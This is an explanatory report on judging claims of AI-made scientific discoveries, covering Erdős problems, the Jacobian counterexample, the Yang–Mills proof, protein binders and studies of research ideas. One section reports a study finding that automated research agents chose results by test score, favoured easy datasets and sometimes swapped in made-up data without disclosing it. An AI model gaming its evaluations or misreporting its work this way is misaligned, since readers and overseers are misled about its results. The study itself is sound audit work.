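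Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the term "existence proof" for results like these. They show that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but not how often or on which kinds of problems.

### The 2025 debate about novel insights

In 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote in an online post that language models had never done anything important and had produced "precisely zero" new insights in any science. In response, Abram Demski asked readers for counterexamples in *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025).

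Demski told a story he had heard at second hand or further. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist then searched for the idea, expecting to find it already published, but found nothing. Demski concluded only that the number of insights was above zero. Even if the story is accurate, nobody knows how many other chemists asked similar questions and got useless answers. The failed search is also only weak evidence that the idea was new.

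In another example, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that OpenAI's o1-pro had suggested a new idea for immunotherapy. One commenter pointed out that Unutmaz was an enthusiastic early tester of OpenAI's models. Another asked whether the idea had worked in practice, and whether models were proposing hundreds of ideas, most of which failed.

The most detailed argument was about Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses. A team led by the microbiologist José Penadés had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team gave the system the question, and it returned five hypotheses. One matched the answer the team had found but not yet published. The team had not thought of one of the others and considered it worth investigating.

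Sceptics raised three objections:

- **Several guesses.** One commenter thought the extra hypotheses made the result less impressive, because people who already know the answer are likely to recognise something like it among several suggestions.
- **Clues.** Another found that the team had published a related result and had included it in the system's input.
- **Choice of problem.** The same commenter argued that the team had picked a question that it knew had a satisfying answer. A scientist starting a new project has no such assurance.

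Defenders replied that all five hypotheses made sense, and that a match was still impressive if nobody had picked the five from a much longer list. They also argued that a few guesses seldom solve a hard problem, even when its answer is easy to recognise.

The defenders have a point about the number of guesses, because five guesses can make a lucky match at most five times as likely as one. If each hypothesis had a 1 per cent chance of matching by luck, five would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing a match. The clues could matter far more. A related paper might raise the chance for each hypothesis from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, and nobody measured its effect. A better test would run the system with and without the related paper on many unpublished findings, and count every answer. The hypothesis that was new to the team could eventually provide even better evidence, because nobody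 knew the answer when the system proposed it.

Other examples raised the question of who deserves the credit. One reply proposed FunSearch's cap set of 512 points. Another objected that FunSearch's language model was one component of a larger search system, and that Google's engineers could not simply keep running that system to get more theorems.

A third reply discussed a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez, who credited language models with suggesting an interesting conjecture and finding a more elegant proof than their own. The models had also written many wrong proofs, and the three had picked out the good one by hand. The commenter did not think this ruled out an insight, because mathematicians also discard most of their half-formed ideas and sometimes find something useful in a failure. The commenter argued that if a model generates the ideas and a person filters them, the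 two have produced the insight together. Wyeth said the example shifted his view slightly, but noted that people had proved the result first and that it might not be new.

This is a good argument about credit, but it does not remove the need to count the failures. A person who filters a model's ideas spends time on the bad ones, so whether the partnership is worthwhile depends on how many there are. If the filtering is unreliable, the total number of ideas the model produced also affects whether to believe the result.

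During the debate, Wyeth said that he would count a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had constructed for the purpose. An OpenAI model later met that standard when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946, in May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the solution of this and two other famous Erdős problems as a watershed. Such successes show that the number of important results is not zero, even if we don't know how many attempts failed.

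Claims of AI discovery are harder to settle outside mathematics. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicts that AI will make discoveries most easily in mathematics, because a computer can verify a theorem. It predicts years of dispute in other fields, partly because "novel" and "useful" are matters of judgement. It also predicts that when researchers develop an idea through many exchanges with a model, they will struggle to work out afterwards how much the model contributed.

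### A study that published its failures

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave a full count of the results when an AI system attempted 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The system wrote proofs in ordinary language and checked them itself, and human experts then graded the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
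|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the system judged possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers the experts graded | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| New solutions found without human help | 4 |

The system's own check was a weak filter, since more than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that missed its point. A proof checker would not have caught these if the formal statement had contained the same misreading.

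The same study supports several success rates. The system gave a technically correct answer in 31.5 per cent of graded cases and a meaningful one in 6.5 per cent, but it found new solutions to only 0.6 per cent of the problems it attempted. An announcement that reported only the four new solutions would have been true, but readers could not have calculated any of these rates from it.

The number of new solutions also fell as people searched the literature further. A February 2026 version of the paper counted five, after Feng and colleagues reclassified one solution as an independent rediscovery. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the later figure of four. It also describes Erdős Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in a separate effort. The problem turned out to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team.

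Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. They also conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. The solved problems were probably among the easiest, so the low success rate understates how difficult the remaining ones were for the system.

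### Fixing the denominator in advance

Feng and colleagues counted failures on whatever problems the website listed as open. Adamczewski and Bloom also controlled which problems they counted. Bloom selected 68 conjectures for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Five models then each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

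A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems, and the other four models settled none. Each model had one attempt at each problem, so this difference could be luck. A model with a 4 per cent average chance of success would fail all 68 about 6 per cent of the time. But GPT-6 Astra settled both conjectures in every further attempt, so its successes were reproducible.

Adamczewski and Bloom reported these further attempts separately because they varied the budget and the setup. GPT-6 Astra settled three more conjectures, two of them in only one of three attempts. On 56 others, it failed in all 172 completed attempts. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 per solution in the main test. If Adamczewski and Bloom had reported only the final total, five out of 68 would have seemed to come from the original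 $300 budget.

They also disclosed and corrected a pricing mistake. They had enforced the budget using an older model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. At the real prices, one disproof had cost $405, so they removed it from the main score.

Even with a fixed set of problems, the success count depends on how results are combined. The First Proof project tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Tao reports that expert referees passed at least one answer to seven of the ten. A problem counted if any of the four systems solved it, so a user with access to only one of them should expect at most seven solutions, and probably fewer.

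What counts as one success can also be unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent settled nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Some problems have several parts or variants, so the nine statements came from seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously solved.

### When AI systems choose which results to report

So far, people have done most of the selecting, but some AI systems now carry out whole machine learning research projects, from hypothesis to finished paper, and decide which experiments to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The task was to decide whether a string of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule. The researchers invented it, so it could not have been in either system's training data.

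Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into training data to fit a method, validation data to compare versions of it, and test data for a final measurement. If they choose between versions by test score, the winner's score tends to be too high because of the optimiser's curse.

To find out whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues took five versions of a method from each of 20 research projects. In the original results, the best version on training and validation data also had the best test score, the second-best version had the second-best score, and so on. They then inverted the test scores, giving the best version the worst score and the worst version the best, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before. Each system made 200 choices in each condition:

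| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Inverting the test scores changed both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version about half the time. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the systems used the test scores to select results.

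The experiment does not measure how much this inflates published scores, which depends on the number of versions and the size of the test. Suppose five versions are equally good and each is right about 75 per cent of the time. The highest score would be, on average, about half a percentage point too high on a test of 10,000 examples, the size Luo and colleagues used, and about five points too high on a test of 100.

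A system can also make its results look better by choosing easy tests. Luo and colleagues gave the systems 20 datasets with uninformative names, spread across five levels of difficulty, and asked them to select four. When The AI Scientist v2 was given only the names, 18.0 per cent of its selections came from the easiest level, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. When it was also given the best previous score on each dataset, the figure rose to 47.1 per cent. Previous scores were higher on the easier datasets, so the system could use them to identify the easy ones.

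Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It took the first four on the list in 82.4 per cent of the runs in which it made a selection. Luo and colleagues also gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy. When a particular one came first in the instructions, it reported only that one in all 20 runs. They found no sign that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

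They also checked whether the systems trained on the test data by changing 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random. A method that used the data properly should then score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data, and its papers did not always mention this.

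A reader of the finished paper would have little chance of noticing that failures had gone unreported. Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of fault, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model to identify the faulty ones. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Among projects that had selected favourable test results, the share it caught rose from 32 to 67 per cent.

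The logs contain useful evidence, but this auditor is too unreliable to give a final verdict. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would have a fault. The researchers planted some of the faults themselves, and natural ones may be harder to find. Both research systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer systems. But a system that chooses results by test score will have the same bias whichever model it uses.

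### Failures missing from the literature

AI systems also learn from papers that people have already selected. Researchers are more likely to write up and publish an experiment that worked than one that found nothing, which is known as publication bias. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a measure of the result, called the null result gap:

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

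For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be 92 per cent. The second is 36 per cent, from a project that repeated 100 studies, so the gap is 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. All three figures may be somewhat too high, because a failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. Mathematics probably has a much smaller gap, since most published theorems are true.

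Chauhan argues that an AI research system could worsen the bias in three steps. A search for papers about a hypothesis tends to find those that support it, a language model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automatic reviewer favours confident claims. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is about 2.18.

That number is only an illustration, because Chauhan based the multipliers loosely on studies of related biases and nobody has measured them in a working system. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out a step that corrects the bias, as a deliberate search for failed replications might.

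Chauhan illustrates the risk with ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily leaves a person with less of it. Many early papers supported the theory, but a large replication by several laboratories in 2016 found little evidence for it. A system that found only the early papers could, without inventing anything, propose a sensible-looking research programme based on the theory, and an automatic reviewer with the same papers would probably approve it.

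Models can also miss warnings about papers they have read. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that were retracted or under suspicion, and none mentioned the retractions or suspicions. That model is now old, and a system could look up retractions in a database, but it could not find failed experiments that nobody recorded. Chauhan therefore wants researchers to publish null results in a form that AI systems can search.

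If AI systems publish only their successes, later systems will draw on a literature that omits even more failures. They may also treat several AI-written papers as independent confirmation when all of them relied on the same biased sources.

### What a report should disclose

The cases above suggest what readers need in order to interpret a reported AI discovery:

1. **Problems:** how many the system tried, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results.
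2. **Attempts:** how many the system made at each problem, and how someone chose the one in the report.
3. **Cost:** the total spent, including failures.
4. **Human help:** the prompts, any hints or papers supplied, and any sorting of the answers by hand.
5. **Earlier work:** where the researchers looked for previous solutions, and any they found after publication.
6. **Checking:** who judged the answers, how many they saw, and how often the same check passes bad work.
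7. **Records:** the logs and code, as Luo and colleagues recommend, and a description of what the system could read, including how many null results it contained.

How much each item matters depends on the claim. Readers can believe a machine-checked proof without any of them, though a buyer deciding whether to pay for the system needs the first three. For an untested biological hypothesis, the number of attempts and the reliability of the check are part of the evidence. Protein designers already report some of this information when they say how many of their designs bound the target.

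Developers have reasons to withhold some prompts and logs. These can reveal commercial secrets, and few readers would work through the records of 4,000 attempts. In its October release, OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. A random sample of complete logs, including failures, would be more informative than a larger set the developer picked.

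Sometimes it is impossible to find out how many attempts were made. For example, nobody can count all the chemists who have asked a model for help with a synthesis. To test whether the model is good at this, a researcher can instead choose a set of unsolved synthesis problems in advance, try the model's suggestions in the laboratory and report every result.

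## Which parts of an AI discovery can be checked?

There are four separate questions to ask about an AI discovery: whether it is true, new, important and explanatory. Several discoveries in 2026 received enough public scrutiny to show how far people can answer each question. In mathematics, computers quickly confirmed that proofs were correct, but people had to establish what the proofs meant and who deserved credit. In biology, answering even a simple question of fact required laboratory work.

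### A counterexample anyone can check

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a very casual post on X and reports that he used Anthropic's model Fable 5.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps are reversible near every point, meaning that different inputs give different outputs if they are close enough together. This happens exactly when the map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is a nonzero constant. According to the conjecture, inputs that are far apart must then give different outputs too.

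Alpöge's map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

According to Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a checker only has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for instance, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), is dated the day of the announcement and reports that Lean verifications appeared the same day.

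Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant is constant only if about 1,300 of its coefficients are zero, and each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. It was also easy to establish that the map was new, because specialists would have known if anyone had already refuted such a famous conjecture.

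The check gives no hint of why all those coefficients vanish. By 21 July a geometric explanation was available, and Tao wrote it out in more elementary terms. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such pairs:

- (t − 1) and (t² − 5t + 6)
- (t − 2) and (t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 3) and (t² − 3t + 2)

Multiplication is therefore not reversible overall, because the cubic alone doesn't determine which pair it came from. But it is reversible locally if the root of the linear polynomial is kept apart from the roots of the quadratic, a condition Tao adds. A slight change to the pair then moves each root only slightly, so the roots can't swap places, and the cubic is enough to recover the pair.

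The pairs refute the conjecture only if they also form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that they do if one chooses the right slice of a larger space, but says that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why this works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but leaves its coefficients unexplained. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, up to simple changes of variable. Readers have to judge whether the final calculation also explains them, because a proof assistant can't.

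An AI system may still help find explanations. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations, but people had to judge whether the result made the counterexample easier to understand.

### Is the theorem the one announced?

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026), and physicists use it to describe the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. They used it successfully for decades without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The new proof therefore matters mainly for the foundations of the subject and is unlikely to change any experimental prediction.

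The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. There is also a Lean version. OpenAI gave the material to five experts in mathematical and theoretical physics, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements were standard and whether the Lean version agreed with the written one.

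On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They concluded that for a problem like this, a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, but it is harder to establish that the theorem proved is the one announced.

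A formal statement that is too weak is easier to miss than one that is false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to such claims on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example of a false statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If someone types this into Lean using its natural numbers, which include zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but will reject every attempt to prove it, so the mistake eventually comes to light. A statement that accidentally claims too little can have a valid proof, which Lean will accept.

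Some readers may also assume that Lean has checked more than it has. OpenAI's October release included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Papers with no Lean code may simply contain mistakes, and three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error.

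Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. In his view, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. If a mistaken definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that accidentally covered too many groups would only weaken the theorem, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

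Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A correct proof of the right theorem may still explain little. OpenAI produced a proof that starts where one of quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen's papers left off. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen calls its reasoning "interesting but opaque". He thought he might check all the calculations in an afternoon, but he would not learn from them why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. Those answers would help other researchers use the idea, so a proof without them is less valuable even if it is equally certain.

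### Correct proofs and disputed credit

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean can't detect this kind of fault, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

The Yang–Mills committee drew criticism for keeping the proof private while it checked the mathematics and who should get credit. It released the Lean proof, with a part still missing, on 10 November, as Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. On 25 November it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still favoured a short, fixed delay so that a proof could appear with an account of what it establishes. But they thought the physics community should decide the policy, and they agreed not to hold back any more material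 until it had done so.

An earlier dispute was about whether a model had learned from mathematicians' private work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a Lean-verified proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a fluid pushed by an outside force can develop infinite values in a finite time. According to *No. 025* (Torres, 2026), a digest of news about AI in science, 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours.

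Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and they had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem*, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had used those sessions. Employees told him that it did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work beforehand.

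Torres also quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who argues that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Settling credit would require knowing what was in the model's training data and what the agents read, and OpenAI holds most of that information.

### Proteins that bind

A proof assistant cannot confirm a claim about a protein. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported a large test of Claude's ability to design minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it.

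Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, ran specialised design programs, and picked 30 designs per target in each run. Anthropic's staff gave no scientific guidance after the initial prompt of about 30,000 tokens. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27 per cent, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the results inconclusive.

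The success rate differed between the main runs:

| Model and method | Limits on time and computing | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but focus may not be the only reason. When it worked on all the targets together, it had less than 1,000 GPU-hours for each. The single-target runs also included two targets that were missing from the combined runs.

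Anthropic compares these rates with a typical 10 to 15 per cent, a figure it calculated from a public database. The comparison is approximate because the other teams in the database worked on a different mix of targets. Most of Anthropic's targets are standard benchmarks, and Claude could have learned from earlier successes with them. To guard against this, Anthropic added two newer targets and told Claude to make sure its designs were original. One target, a protein called RBX1, allows a closer comparison because it was also used in a design competition. Mythos Preview's success rate was 40 per cent, and the competition entrants' was 3.7 per cent.

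Success rates for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind, but 90 designs are too few to rule out a success rate of a few per cent. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

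These results are fairly strong evidence that Claude can design proteins that bind, because outside laboratories did the tests and Anthropic reported the failures and published its prompts and data. Anthropic still plans further measurements to confirm the success rates and how tightly the proteins bind.

A protein that binds to its target may still fail to treat a disease. It may have no effect because it attaches to a part of the target that isn't involved in how the target works. Even if it blocks the target, it may also attach to other proteins, break down too quickly in the body or provoke an immune reaction. Anthropic itself says that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that designing a tight binder is only the first step towards one. The tests establish whether the proteins bind, but the importance of any one of them depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

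### A repeat pattern in viral DNA

A month later, Anthropic made a claim that was harder to assess. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system linked to a series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic described the pattern as reminiscent of CRISPR and said its scientists had given Claude only high-level direction.

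According to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), 950 agents had flagged the pattern after 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours of work. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claimed that nobody had described the repeats around it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He said his team had already found the pattern and had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic denied that Claude had learned from his conversations. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he says his unpublished doctoral work described the pattern before Claude did. In mid-October, who had found it first was still in dispute.

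Anyone with the DNA sequences can easily check whether the repeats exist. Novelty is harder to check. Even a perfect search of the published literature would have missed an unpublished thesis, so someone could have found the repeats before Claude even if no publication describes them.

It is also possible that Mestre found the pattern first and Claude later found it independently. In that case Anthropic would be wrong about who found it first but right about what Claude can do. If his conversations had reached the model, the find would be much weaker evidence of Claude's ability to make discoveries. A similar question arose when a hypothesis from Google's AI co-scientist matched an unpublished finding, but in that case the team had knowingly supplied a related paper.

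Anthropic could provide useful evidence by letting an independent auditor examine the training data and the agents' logs. Someone could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's first relevant conversation. If that model found the pattern, the original result could be explained without leaked information. If it didn't, it might have failed because it lacked that information or because it was a weaker model.

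Researchers who test AI systems already try to avoid this problem by using results that have never appeared online. For example, the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected unpublished problems that take leading physicists about a day to solve (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). In September leading models solved about 60 per cent of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90 per cent. The dispute over the DNA pattern suggests also asking contributors whether they have ever discussed their problems with a chatbot.

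Some biologists objected to calling the find a discovery. MIT Technology Review quotes a widely shared post arguing that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. In their view, the real discovery is working out what such a system does.

The history of CRISPR supports them. Researchers in Japan noticed its unusual repeats in a bacterium in 1987. It took until 2007 for experiments to show that the repeats belong to an immune system that protects bacteria against viruses, and in 2012 researchers showed how to use it to cut DNA at a chosen place. The first observation was necessary, but it did not explain anything or show how important the system would be. Many other odd repeats may never matter. Claude's find could still save biologists a lot of searching if the enzyme system proves interesting, and Anthropic has its own laboratory where it can study the system.

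### Ideas waiting for experiments

AI systems can now suggest far more candidates than laboratories can test. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. This suggests that testing is a common bottleneck, but it doesn't show that laboratories are neglecting good ideas, because many of the untested hypotheses may be poor ones that scientists would once have discarded sooner.

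Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and its scientists think of 12. If an AI system raises the number of hypotheses to 50, the laboratory can still test only 10. It will make more discoveries only if those 10 are better than the ones it would have tested before.

The protein experiment shows how large this benefit can be. At a success rate of 12.5 per cent, the middle of the range Anthropic gives as typical, a laboratory has to test eight designs on average to find one that binds, compared with fewer than four at Claude's overall rate. But a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins side by side in the same way, whereas finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme does may take a series of different experiments, each depending on the result of the one before.

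AI can also speed up the analysis that follows an experiment. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument data from a routine chemical sample. Within 25 minutes, Claude calculated the sample's purity as 96.4 per cent, compared with the contract laboratory's 96.33 per cent. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, largely because samples wait in a queue. Anthropic notes, however, that testing new protein designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

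A lack of money also limits testing. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic describes scientists who want to run 100 experiments but can pay for only 10. He expects models to help them choose which hypotheses to pursue.

Marinka Zitnik, who develops AI for medicine at Harvard, has proposed ways to link hypotheses to experiments. A closer link would help because many hypotheses are too vague to test. For example, "Worn-out cells contribute to ageing" does not specify which cells to remove or what to measure afterwards. A more testable version is "Removing these cells from old mice will improve their grip strength within eight weeks", which also lets a laboratory estimate the cost of the experiment. The laboratory could then start with the cheapest experiments, but if it always did so, it might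 never reach the slow and expensive ones that matter most. To avoid that, it has to judge how important an idea is before testing it.

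## Can anyone judge a research idea before it is tested?

A laboratory that can test only ten of its 50 hypotheses has to choose which ten before seeing any results. If experts or AI models could do this well, their ratings could also provide the check that search and training lack. To study this, researchers have asked experts to rate ideas before and after somebody carried them out, and have collected forecasts of experimental results and scored them later.

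### Ratings before and after the experiment

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to propose new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model evened out their style so that the writing would not reveal who wrote them. The 79 expert reviewers did not know which proposals came from the agent. For novelty, they gave the agent's proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 and the researchers' proposals 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the agent and 4.68 for the researchers, were too close to show a difference.

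The agent's ideas came from a larger search than the human writers' ideas. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a judge model picked the most promising. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, only slightly above their typical one.

The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers at random, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66.0 and 71.9 per cent of the time. The best judge model agreed with the experts on 53.3 per cent of the ideas.

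In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each received a random idea from within their preferred topics and could change only experimental details. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

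| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The clearest result is that the AI ideas lost their early lead. They ended up with lower averages than the human ideas, but that difference could be due to chance because there were so few projects.

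Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the AI ideas originally included human evaluation of the outputs, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. But the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' when Si and colleagues left those six out. The optimiser's curse may also have contributed, because the agent's ideas were selected from thousands for looking good on paper, while each human writer submitted just one.

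The overall scores that ideas received before the experiments were only weakly correlated with their scores afterwards, at −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement among the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, though with 24 ideas chance could easily produce that figure. The samples are also too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, and disagreement between reviewers would hide part of it. But the study provides no evidence that funding the highest-rated proposals would have led to better projects. It covers only prompting methods and a 2024 model, so it can't show whether ratings work better in fields with firmer theory.

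### Borrowed ideas that pass as new

An idea's novelty, unlike its effectiveness, can be checked without an experiment, by searching for earlier work that resembles it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts did this for 50 research documents written by AI. They concluded that 24 per cent of the documents, without acknowledging their sources, either paraphrased an existing method part for part or borrowed significantly from earlier work.

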